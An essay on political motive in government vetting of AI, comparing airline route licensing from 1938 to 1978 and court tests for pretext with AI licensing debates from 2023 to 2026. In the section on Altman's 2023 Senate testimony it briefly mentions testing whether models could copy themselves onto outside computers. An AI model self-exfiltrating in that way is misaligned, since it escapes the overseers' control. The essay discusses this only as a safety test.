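# Can Government Vetting of AI Be Neutral? Political Motive in the Regulation of AI and Earlier Technologies

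## What neutral vetting means and how a hidden motive can be detected

Vetting is an official check that a product or company must pass, by law or under pressure, before the product can be sold or used. Governments have vetted airlines, broadcasters, medicines and encryption methods for decades. More recently they have begun to vet artificial intelligence (AI), deciding which models companies may release, which companies the state should trust, and what the models may say. Supporters describe this as a safety measure, but skeptics from several political camps suspect that officials will use it to help friends, hurt critics or keep new firms out.

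Suppose an official delays the release of a company's new AI model, saying it could help criminals break into computer systems. The company's chief executive has spent the past year attacking the government in interviews. The official might have delayed the same model from any company. But if she would have approved it from a company that had kept quiet, safety is a pretext, a stated reason that is not the real one. Her letter to the company would read the same in both cases, so it can't show whether her motive was political.

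Vetting is neutral if it would reach the same result if the company's politics, friends and ownership were different but the evidence of risk were the same. This standard applies to results, so an official who strongly dislikes a company can still vet it neutrally.

How hard the standard is to meet depends on what the official is judging. An official who vets capabilities judges what a model can do. Testers might give it a hundred pieces of software, ask it to find the security flaws, and count the successes. Another team with the same access can repeat the test, and the count does not depend on who owns the company. Testing still requires judgement, because someone has to choose the tasks, decide which models to test and say what score is dangerous. But outsiders can see those choices and argue with them.

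In the vetting of interests, the official judges whom a model or its maker serves, based on who owns the company, where its loyalties lie, whether the model leans politically, and whether the firm will accept the state's terms. The definition of neutrality is hard to apply here because it asks us to vary politics and ownership while the evidence of risk stays fixed, and in this kind of vetting they are a large part of the evidence. Sometimes they should be, since a company whose home government can order it to hand over customers' data poses a risk that an identical model from another country does not. But the official must predict how a company would behave under pressure, which no test settles in advance, and the company's public statements are among the few things she has to go on. She can then come to treat criticism of the government as a sign of unreliability, even if nobody set out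 to punish it. A standard of "trustworthiness" leaves nearly all of this discretion in place, while a published rule about a checkable fact, such as a ceiling on foreign state ownership, removes some of it.

### Capture and political misuse

Either the industry or the government can bias vetting. In regulatory capture, the industry's influence leads the regulator to serve the firms it oversees. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler's classic statement of this idea, argues that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

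Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state has a power to coerce that no private party shares, and an industry can try to buy the use of that power to get subsidies, limits on new entrants, restrictions on rival products or fixed prices. Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that a firm usually has to share subsidies with everyone in the sector, including newcomers. A barrier to entry keeps newcomers out. Even a modest clause that exempts existing firms from a new requirement raises the relative cost of starting up. Industry tends to prevail over voters because each firm has a lot at stake, while an ordinary voter has little reason to study trucking rules.

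Stigler's evidence included trucking rules. In the 1930s American states limited the size and weight of trucks, and he found stricter limits where railway freight hauls were short, which is where trucks competed hardest with trains. That looks like railways using regulation to protect themselves from competition. Carrigan and Coglianese cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's objection that states with long hauls may simply have had fewer people, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on empty roads, so the pattern could reflect either capture or concern for public safety. They also think Stigler's claim that industry acquires regulation "as a rule" is too strong, since Congress and the agencies deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade or so of his article, and industries fought many of the period's environmental rules and lost.

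In political misuse, the pressure instead runs from the state to the company, as officials bend a rule to reward allies or punish critics. Stigler's article allows for this. Its opening lines, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as its *Quote of the Day* (2018), describe the state as "a potential resource or threat to every industry in the society", though the article is mostly about the state as a resource.

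An American lawsuit alleged a hidden motive of this kind. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, claimed that Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed the firms she supervised to drop the NRA because of its advocacy, although the stated concern was financial risk. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly", as quoted in The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) points out that the Court had to assume at that stage that the NRA's allegations were true, so it did not decide what Vullo had done. A federal appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *National Rifle Association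 of America v. Vullo*, so the misuse remains an allegation.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why one can't spot a bad rule by looking at who supports it. Yandle, an economist who went to Washington in 1976 to review proposed regulations, was surprised that people from the regulated industries were sometimes afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained this using the laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them out of religious conviction. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut legal competitors for the day. Politicians get a moral case from one group and resources from the other, and the rule lasts because both groups want to keep it.

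Yandle did not admire such rules, but his example does not make the closing law a mistake. Whether the law is good depends on what it does to drinking and to the people who run bars, not on the bootlegger's enthusiasm. The bootlegger's support is still a reason to read the details, since a profiteer will care a great deal about exemptions and start dates that the sincere believer hardly notices. The moral argument deserves some scrutiny too. An economist who had served under several administrations applied the theory to that experience in *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018) and concluded that the alliance turns up everywhere, but that the kind of moral argument that wins can vary dramatically from one administration to the next.

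### Five questions for any decision

Neither the effect of a decision nor who supported it shows why officials made it, so the evidence has to come from the process they followed. Five questions cover most of what an outsider can hope to find out.

1. Did the officials write down and publish their criteria beforehand?
2. Did they treat comparators alike? (A comparator is a similar company or product whose treatment shows whether a decision was even-handed.)
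3. Did they depart from their usual procedure?
4. What did they say at the time?
5. Could someone independent overturn the decision?

Much of this list goes back to a housing case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977). In 1971 a non-profit developer asked a Chicago suburb to rezone 15 acres for 190 townhouses for people on low and moderate incomes, which would probably have been racially integrated. The suburb had about 64,000 residents, of whom 27 were black, and its board refused by six votes to one. The Court held that an unequal racial effect is rarely enough to prove a discriminatory motive, and that judges should also look at the background of a decision, the sequence of events, any departures from normal practice and what officials said at the time.

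The evidence mostly favored the village. It had zoned the land for single-family houses since 1959 and adopted its policy on where apartments could go in 1962, long before the developer appeared. Criteria set before a company appears cannot have been aimed at it. The Court remarked that it would have had "a far different case" if the village had changed the zoning on hearing of the project. The board had also applied its apartment policy to other applicants, imperfectly but often enough that the judges would not infer discrimination. Such comparisons are harder to make for frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because only a handful of companies make them and no two models are quite the same. The Court added that deciding comparable cases fairly does not excuse a single discriminatory act.

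The board had followed its usual procedure, and the planning commission had even held two extra hearings, partly to accommodate the developer. Nobody had asked the village's own planner for an opinion. The Court found this "curious" but did not pursue it, because the developer had not proved what part the planner normally played. Recognising a departure from routine requires knowing the routine, which is a problem for any vetting system in its first year. A decision can also depart from the norm in its substance. The Court cited an Oklahoma city that refused to rezone a site for low-income housing although all the surrounding land already had the zoning in question, and two planning directors, one current and one former, saw no planning reason to refuse.

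The statements in the village's minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. Such records are better evidence than explanations officials give after a lawsuit begins, though a careful official can keep a bad reason out of the minutes.

Independent review matters for fairness, and also because someone who can overturn a decision can usually demand the documents behind it. Without those documents, much of the rest of the inquiry is guesswork. Vetting that is officially voluntary, but that no company dares to skip, may produce no formal order for a court to examine.

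### How American courts infer a motive

When a critic of the government says that an official punished them for speaking, American courts generally use a two-step test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an Ohio schoolteacher without tenure, had told a radio station about a memo on teachers' dress, and the school board then declined to renew his contract. The board's letter cited both the call to the station and obscene gestures he had made at pupils.

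A lower court ordered the school to take Doyle back because protected speech had played a substantial part in the decision. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning. Under its test, the challenger must first show that protected speech was a "substantial" or "motivating" factor. The government still wins if it then proves, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The Court worried that a weak employee could otherwise protect his job by saying something controversial just before his review. By the same reasoning, the maker of a dangerous product should not be able to escape regulation by attacking the regulator.

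The first step is easier to meet than it sounds, because speech need not be the only reason or even the main one. Officials rarely act for a single reason, as the Court said in *Arlington Heights*. Most of the fight is over the second step, where the government must show that it *would* have made the same decision anyway, not just that it lawfully *could* have. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California repeated this distinction in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) and found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the AI company. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that an appeals court saw no retaliation in a parallel case a month later.

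Pretext is a separate matter, because a stated reason can be false even when no one has punished a critic. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to include a question about citizenship. He said that the Justice Department had asked for the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Some 12,000 pages of internal documents showed that he had started work on the question about a week into the job, with no sign that he was considering voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". Commerce staff tried to get a request from two other sources before the Secretary went to the Attorney General himself. After the Justice Department sent its request, it declined to discuss other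 ways of getting the data. The Court concluded that the sole stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

The ruling is narrow. Judges may not throw out a decision merely because officials had additional, undisclosed reasons or were influenced by politics, both of which the Court regards as normal. They will look beyond the official record only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior", so a challenger needs some evidence of a hidden motive before the court will help to find more. The Court sent the citizenship question back for an honest explanation without declaring the question itself unlawful, and four of the nine justices objected even to that. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for three of them, warned that political opponents can easily accuse any administration of pretext, and that courts will face endless cases if they believe such accusations on thin evidence.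 His warning is also fair outside the courtroom, because a motive that fits the facts is still only a suspicion until a court, an audit or a document establishes it.

Proof of a bad motive does not settle whether a decision was right. The school board may have resented Doyle's phone call and still been right not to keep him, and an official who enjoys delaying a critic's AI model may be delaying one that really does help people break into computer systems. In such a case, the bad motive is a reason to have someone else review the evidence again, but a poor reason to release the model.

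The five questions will not reveal mistakes made by honest officials. In an example from Yandle's article, American regulators required catalytic converters on cars to cut pollution. The converters needed unleaded petrol, which cost more, so thrifty drivers used leaded petrol and ruined them. By Yandle's account, this caused more pollution than a slight change to engines would have. He thought regulators often prefer simple, uniform rules like this because they are easy to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. Such rules also have what he called "a false ring of fairness". A safety test for AI could likewise apply equally to every company but measure the wrong thing.

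## Airline routes, 1938 to 1978: a licensing board that kept out new competitors

From 1938 to 1978, an airline that wanted to carry passengers between American states needed a certificate for each route from the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), a federal agency. The board decided whether the public needed the flights, who should operate them and what a ticket should cost. Another agency checked whether the planes were safe. The board did not approve a new major airline in those forty years.

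Congress set up this system during the Depression, when many small airlines were struggling and depended on government airmail contracts. Airline executives wanted it as much as officials did. *How Airline Markets Work...Or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2007) describes the 1938 law as a success for the industry, which obtained protection from competition. The sixteen airlines already flying the main routes automatically received certificates for them and became known as the trunk airlines. Anyone else had to show that a new service met the "public convenience and necessity", a phrase that left the board to decide what the public needed.

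Officials believed that competition between airlines could be wasteful. A federal aviation report of 1935, which Borenstein and Rose quote, called it folly to let half a dozen airlines "eke out a hand-to-mouth existence" on a route with enough traffic for one good service. Elizabeth Bailey, an economist who sat on the board in its last years and helped to dismantle it, traces this mistake in *Air Transportation Deregulation* to a comparison with railways. A competing railway has to lay a second track, but airlines share airports and the sky, which governments provide.

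### What a newcomer had to do

A company that wanted to start an airline had to apply for particular routes and carried the burden of proof. The board also had to agree to consider the application, and in the early 1970s it considered none because it had a moratorium on new routes. At other times it could narrow a request in advance. In Kennedy, Casey and colleagues' *Competition in the Airlines* (1977), a printed debate, Lamar Muse, the president of the Texas airline Southwest, said that he had applied to fly fourteen routes from Chicago's Midway airport and that the board cut the case to the six largest before holding a hearing.

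At the hearing, airlines already on the route could object. When fourteen companies applied to carry air freight in 1946, the passenger airlines opposed all of them, and the board held 65 days of hearings, took in some 30,000 pages of evidence and needed more than three years to reach a final decision. The Second Circuit's *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959) recounts earlier rulings that required the board to hear competing applications for the same route together, which made cases even larger. The rulings kept the board from awarding a route before it had heard every applicant, but they also let an established airline turn a newcomer's case into a contest by applying for the route itself.

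The newcomer still had to win on the merits, and the board gave great weight to the airline already there. Even a trunk airline had to show that it would not harm the incumbent before it could join a route. A newcomer's best argument was usually a lower fare, but that was also what would harm the incumbent most. The board could also forbid the fare. It approved most general increases that the airlines proposed, but it usually rejected discounts as unfair to competitors or to other passengers. It would not even let airlines charge less for flights on older, slower planes. Stephen Breyer, the law professor (and later Supreme Court justice) who organised Senate hearings on the board in 1975, recalled in PBS's *Up for Debate* that the board's enforcement staff had spent about 95 percent of their time on fares that were too low.

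The best-known figures on new entry are counts of applications for trunk certificates. *Airline Deregulation*, written by the conservative Heritage Foundation around the start of 1978, reported that 79 airlines had applied since 1950 and that the board had granted none. Later accounts usually give the same figures for 1950 to 1974. The zero is better established than the 79. Bailey dates it from 1938 to 1976, and Borenstein and Rose also find no new national passenger airline after 1938. The 79 is harder to interpret because it leaves out companies that saw no point in applying and presumably includes some that deserved to be turned down. Still, by the Heritage Foundation's figures, passenger traffic had grown more than 240-fold since 1938, and it is hard to believe that no applicant in that time had a sound plan.

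The board did admit smaller airlines. After the Second World War it licensed "local service" carriers to link small towns to the main network, but it largely kept them off routes where they would compete with the trunk airlines. In 1978 the local carriers still accounted for less than a tenth of the traffic. By then, mergers had reduced the number of trunk airlines from sixteen to eleven.

The board's rules constrained Federal Express, a cargo company with plenty of customers. It could operate without a certificate only if it used very small aircraft, and in 1975 the board refused its request to fly five bigger ones. So the company flew several small planes wing-tip to wing-tip on busy routes. Congress freed air cargo from these controls in November 1977. Federal Express immediately began buying jets seven times the size of its old planes, and its shipments rose 38 percent in 1978.

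### Fares with and without the board

The board had little power over flights within a single state. An airline that flew only within California or Texas did not need its permission, so critics had an unusually good comparison for the airlines the board regulated.

Bailey gives an example from the 1975 hearings, using 1974 fares. Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) charged $18.75 for the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles, while airlines regulated by the board charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington. At PSA's rate of about 5.5 cents a mile, the Boston trip would have cost about $22, nearly $20 less than the regulated fare, so distance explains little of the difference.

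The investigators looked for causes of the fare gap other than regulation. The two routes had similar traffic, about 915,000 passengers in the west and 981,000 in the east, and weather added no cost. American Airlines and PSA both flew the Boeing 727-200, but American's planes had 121 seats and were 55 percent full on average, while PSA's had 158 seats and were 60 percent full. American therefore carried about 67 passengers a flight and PSA about 95. If the flights cost the same to run, each passenger on American had to cover about 42 percent more of the cost, which would raise the $22 fare to between $31 and $32. That leaves about $10 of the gap unexplained. The airlines' own trade association could account for only about $6 of a difference that was $20 to $30 on most routes.

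The board was also partly responsible for the emptier planes. Because airlines could not compete on price, they competed with more flights, more legroom and better food, until, as Breyer recalled, the regulators stepped in to stop a "great sandwich war".

Texas offers a better comparison, because airlines charging the board's fares and Texas airlines outside its control flew the same route. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had chaired the hearings, said in the 1977 debate that Dallas to San Antonio cost $41 at the board's fare and between $15 and $25 on a Texas airline. Albert Casey, the head of American, objected that the short-haul airlines served no food and did not have to provide transcontinental service, though he put the cost of the food at only about $4 a ticket. Edwin Colodny of Allegheny Airlines said the Texas airlines had used cheap labor. Muse replied that his new pilots started at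 $800 a month and Allegheny's at $750.

Borenstein and Rose report that the regulated airlines earned only ordinary profits because their high fares mostly paid for half-empty planes. Stigler's theory of captured regulators would predict higher profits. The board protected the trunks from new rivals, but they lost much of the benefit by competing with each other. The record does not suggest that the board rejected would-be trunk airlines for their politics, since it rejected all of them.

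### The president's routes

Suspicions of favoritism centered on international routes, where the board only made recommendations. According to the Cato Institute, the president could change its choice of airline for any reason, and courts refused to review his decisions because they considered them foreign policy.

The most bitter of these cases was over the first new transpacific routes in two decades. Eighteen airlines competed for them for four years, and in December 1968, a month before he left office, President Lyndon Johnson chose six. The following April, Time's news story *Airlines* reported that Washington was full of complaints about former Johnson aides who had found well-paid jobs with some of the airlines. The complaints focused on Braniff, a Texas company with strong ties to the administration, and above all on Continental. Continental's president, Robert Six, was a friend of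 Johnson's, and the airline had at various times employed prominent Democrats. Time also reported that it had flown many missions for the CIA in Vietnam. Johnson's decision would have turned Continental from the eleventh-largest trunk airline into a sizable international one.

The reporting establishes those ties, but not that they won Continental its routes. American Airlines had ties to the administration too, since its former chairman was Johnson's commerce secretary, yet Time listed it among the losers. Johnson also had a public reason for redrawing the route map. In his *Letter to the Chairman, Civil Aeronautics Board, on Transoceanic Air Routes*, he asked whether U.S. carriers could compete with the foreign airlines that flew across the Pacific to the East Coast.

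On 24 January 1969, four days after Richard Nixon took office, his *Letter to the Chairman, Civil Aeronautics Board* (1969) rescinded Johnson's decision and promised a new one "upon the merits". In April the White House announced that it had found "no evidence of impropriety" in what Johnson had done. This is fairly strong evidence in Johnson's favor, since Nixon's staff would have gained from finding impropriety. But the new plan took away most of what Johnson's supposed favorites had won. A trade report, *White House Issues Transpacific Directive to CAB* (1969), lists Trans World, Pan American, Northwest and Flying Tiger as the airlines that received new authority. Braniff lost a stopover in Mexico but kept its routes to Hawaii, because the president had no authority over domestic routes. Continental lost everything it had won, at least for the time being.

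Nixon had an economic case for awarding fewer routes. An assistant transportation secretary who had been a Harvard professor calculated that the board's traffic forecasts were 21 to 33 percent too high, and the administration feared that a surplus of American flights would provoke retaliation from Japan. But this was not a reason to cut one airline's routes rather than another's. Nixon's stated objections to Continental's route included its lack of direct service to the South Pacific from the East and Midwest. The board reconsidered and voted three to two to give Continental a route that began in Washington and Baltimore and took in Chicago and Kansas City. As the N.Z. Press Association's *Pacific Air Route Plan Deferred* reported that July, Nixon sent this back too, asking the board to think again about which cities to include. He may have had particular cities in mind, but sending back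 a route that addressed his objection makes his stated reason look weaker.

Later events made Nixon's dealings with airlines look worse. The journalist Louis Kohlmeier wrote that some airlines had made illegal contributions to Nixon's campaign and given jobs to departing White House aides. His article was in a file of press coverage circulated by MacAvoy (1975), an economic adviser to President Gerald Ford. Nixon's choice as chairman of the board, Robert Timm, accepted lavish hospitality from airlines while the board raised fares and stopped awarding new routes. The gifts are documented, but Kohlmeier's account does not show that they led to any particular decision.

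Neither president's motive in the Pacific case is established, in large part because of the procedure. The statute gave no criteria against which to compare a president's choice, and no judge would ask for his documents. It would have been as hard for a president who had decided honestly to prove it as for a critic to prove the opposite.

### The case for the board

Alfred Kahn, the economist who became the board's chairman in 1977 and campaigned to deregulate the industry, explained the original worry in a PBS interview. Airlines have heavy fixed costs, so unrestricted competition might push fares below what it costs to replace planes, and the industry would decay. The airlines also made an argument about fairness between places. Colodny said that busy routes paid for routes with few passengers, so open competition would lower fares in some cities and raise them in others. Washington Monthly's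 *Terminal Sickness* (2012) similarly says that the board kept service in a city like Cincinnati roughly equal, in quality and price, to service in comparable cities like Charlotte.

The claim about small towns was already in doubt before 1978. Kennedy said that a third of the communities in the country had lost their CAB-regulated airline over the previous fifteen years. Colodny replied that half of the places dropped between 1962 and 1976 had produced fewer than five passengers a day. Kennedy's investigators also examined several airlines' books and found no significant cross-subsidy. Asked for an example, Casey offered the San Diego to Los Angeles route, which American flew at a loss to bring passengers to its profitable long flights, an ordinary business practice that has little to do with isolated towns. Congress paid airlines openly to serve those towns, in a program that was supposed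 to end in the 1980s but was still running when Borenstein and Rose wrote in 2007.

According to Kohlmeier's article, the airlines' trade association predicted in 1975 that deregulation would reduce or end service on more than half of the country's non-stop routes. Instead, the number of passengers rose from 207.5 million in 1974 to 721.1 million by about 2010, according to figures from Breyer quoted by the John Locke Foundation. Deregulation does not explain all of this growth, because traffic had grown even faster in the decade before the reform than in the decade after.

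Borenstein and Rose compared fares in 2005 with what the board's old pricing formula would have produced and found them about 30 percent lower, which would have saved passengers some $28 billion that year. But the formula assumed planes that were 55 percent full, and by 2005 they were 77 percent full. If regulated airlines would have filled their planes equally well, the saving would be about 72 percent smaller. Colodny was partly right, since about a quarter of economy passengers paid more than the formula fare and prices stayed higher at airports that one airline dominated.

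Those who feared ruinous competition were right that many airlines would fail. Kahn said that every airline in the first wave of newcomers eventually disappeared except America West. Several established airlines failed too. Judith Hamill, a Chicago airport administrator, told PBS that her father, a jet mechanic at Braniff, was out of work for a couple of years and returned at half his former pay. Passengers could still get flights because other airlines took over the traffic. The board had protected particular airlines on the theory that this was how to protect air service.

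### Safety without the board

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out the board's control of routes and fares and closed the agency at the start of 1985. The act left safety with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft and supervises how airlines operate them. PSA and Southwest had already been flying under FAA rules without needing the board's permission to compete.

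Safety had been part of the argument for limiting competition. By Kahn's account, people worried that airlines forced down to bare operating costs would endanger their passengers. If they were right, abolishing the board should have made the FAA's job noticeably harder. Borenstein and Rose, citing several studies, say there is little evidence of significant interaction between economic and safety regulation.

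Separating safety inspection from route licensing changes which reasons an official can use. An FAA inspector deciding whether an airline maintains its planes properly doesn't need to know whether the route can support another competitor, and an airline that passes can go on to bankrupt its rivals. The board had to consider those rivals because the law required it to prevent destructive competition. Its members could hold open hearings, follow their procedures and act in good faith, and still turn away every newcomer.

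Airlines may be an easy case for this kind of separation, because a crash is hard to hide and damages the airline responsible. A safety regulator would have more reason to care how hard firms compete in an industry where they can gain by neglecting dangers that show up late or fall on outsiders. A safety agency also depends on the companies it checks. Casey boasted in 1977 that airline managements had imposed far tougher standards on themselves than the FAA ever had, which, if true, means the FAA was not setting the standard.

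## Calls to license AI, 2023 to 2026, and the charge that safety rules serve the companies that ask for them

Established airlines welcomed a licensing board in 1938, and it kept new rivals out for forty years. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed to a U.S. Senate subcommittee that a new agency license the most capable AI systems and have the power to revoke those licenses. OpenAI was already a leading AI company and had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, six months earlier.

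According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman proposed requiring models to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether they could copy themselves onto outside computers, and having independent experts audit the results. He thought the amount of computing used to train a model was the easiest way to decide who needed a license, but he preferred to go by dangerous abilities, such as helping someone create a new biological agent. He wanted lighter rules for start-ups, researchers and open-source projects, and said regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google".

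Several people at the Senate hearing saw that licensing could serve the companies it regulated, as airline regulation had. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who also favored licensing, warned of rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Some of Altman's answers weakened his case. When a senator asked whether he would be qualified to run the new system, he said he loved his current job but would happily recommend people. Asked about the concentration of the industry, he saw danger in it but also a benefit, since officials would have fewer companies to watch.

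### Bootleggers on both sides

Three weeks later Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists were people who sincerely feared that AI would cause a catastrophe. His bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government protected a few approved AI vendors from start-ups and open-source competitors. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate* (Confino, 2023) quotes him as saying that big companies "want a government-protected cartel". His firm would not say which companies he meant.

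Andreessen had interests too. He sat on the board of Meta, which was publishing its models' weights, the trained numbers that let anyone run or alter a model. His firm invested in AI start-ups and had also bought shares in OpenAI, so it stood to gain from either a cartel or open competition.

Andreessen concedes in his essay that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he goes on to argue about the risks themselves. But he also says that anyone with a salary or grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed the link Andreessen gave as an example and found Stanford researchers who had reported many benefits of AI along with some dangers. If the term applies to anyone paid to hold a view, it also applies to venture capitalists like Andreessen.

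Two prominent researchers made a narrower charge that October. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's AI research group and now ran a fund that starts AI companies, said that some large firms would rather not compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He called licensing a "colossally dumb idea", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture.

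Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun, replied to Ng that he had left Google to speak freely about the danger. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) also quotes LeCun's reply that Hinton was "inadvertently" helping companies that wanted to ban open models. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but LeCun could still be right, because lobbyists can use a sincere warning.

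### Biden's order

President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), signed at the end of October, told companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). They had to describe how they protected the model from theft and share their safety test results, but they did not need permission to release it. Biden did not ask Congress for a licensing agency.

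By a rough calculation, a training run that reached that threshold would cost about $140 million in chip time, at $2 an hour per chip. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of that speed, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 70 million chip-hours. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at around a fifth of the threshold. When the Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in 2024, it knew of about fifteen companies that would have to report, including owners of very large computing clusters.

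Opponents objected first to the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president broad powers over private companies. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) describes a joint campaign by the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against this use of emergency powers. The administration answered that AI was a national security threat serious enough to justify them. The critics' concern about precedent was reasonable, because the order let the commerce secretary redefine which models had to report, so a later secretary could have lowered the threshold without a vote in Congress.

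The charge of political control was mostly about other parts of the order. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, notes that concerns about "algorithmic discrimination" and "societal harms" helped drive the order. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, saying that it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. In December 2024, Andreessen said that Biden officials had told him in private meetings that the government would allow only two or three large AI companies and shield them from competition. That is one side's recollection, and the order itself set no limit on the number of companies. In July 2024, the review of open models that the order commissioned recommended against restricting them.

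Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the replacement order, signed three days later, called for AI free of ideological bias, in line with his adviser Elon Musk's warnings about "woke AI". The revocation ended the provisions on discrimination and also the reporting rule, which an administration worried only about ideology could have kept, because the rule concerned what models could do.

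### California's two bills

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, proposed a stricter law. In its final form, his bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors each year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued violators. The bill still did not require a license, since developers would have judged the risk themselves.

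OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter did not criticize a single provision. Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed the bill, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up Andreessen Horowitz had funded. Anthropic first asked for amendments to weaken the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. It got much of what it wanted and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk, who owned a rival AI company, supported the bill.

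Meta's objection was based on a real provision. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a dangerous customer, but Meta cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, while the duty to take reasonable care also covered versions that other people altered, unless they had spent more than $10 million on the computing. That would have seriously deterred companies from publishing weights. The duty would also have applied to Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, whose interests differ from those of a small developer.

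Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. Start-up investors, by contrast, had complained that the bill would burden small companies.

Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The law requires developers of models above that threshold to publish basic information about new models and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not require annual audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

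Newsom's objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, so it was probably not his main reason for the veto. He may have been more worried about the lawsuits and audits, which SB 53 dropped. Meanwhile, an advisory group he had appointed, co-led by Li, had recommended transparency rules. The evidence fits both an honest change of mind and a wish to avoid a fight with his state's biggest industry.

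### Sacks and Anthropic

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. In October 2025 Jack Clark, the co-founder who runs its policy work, published an essay that called AI a real and mysterious creature rather than a predictable machine, and said some fear of it was appropriate. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

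Sacks had a reasonable argument about the states. If dozens of legislatures each write their own AI law, even an exempt start-up has to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, and any state can lower its threshold later. A company with a large policy staff copes with this far more easily. But Sacks also complained that Anthropic had positioned itself as a foe of the Trump administration, which has nothing to do with regulatory capture. Because he objected to the company's politics while accusing it of seeking favors from regulators, it is harder to tell which one bothers him.

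Clark called the attack perplexing, since the company agreed with the administration on many subjects. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a longer reply, saying that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so damaging them would make no sense, and that it had proposed an early version of the $500 million exemption. The exemption exists, but a smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still report incidents. Amodei also said that he would prefer a single federal standard.

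Sacks, a venture capitalist, had an ethics waiver that allowed him to work on AI policy while keeping some investments in the industry. Amodei's company also had reasons to like SB 53. Its safety policy had been public since 2023, so the law required little that it was not already doing, while a competitor that published less would have to change. An expert in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, described this as a general pattern in which large companies ask lawmakers to write their existing practices into law so that rivals have to catch up.

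The administration kept trying to block state rules. After two attempts failed in Congress, one in July and one in December, Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws (Michigan Public, 2025). The order divided Republicans. Some welcomed the support of technology billionaires, while others distrusted them as much as Democrats did.

### Money in the 2026 elections

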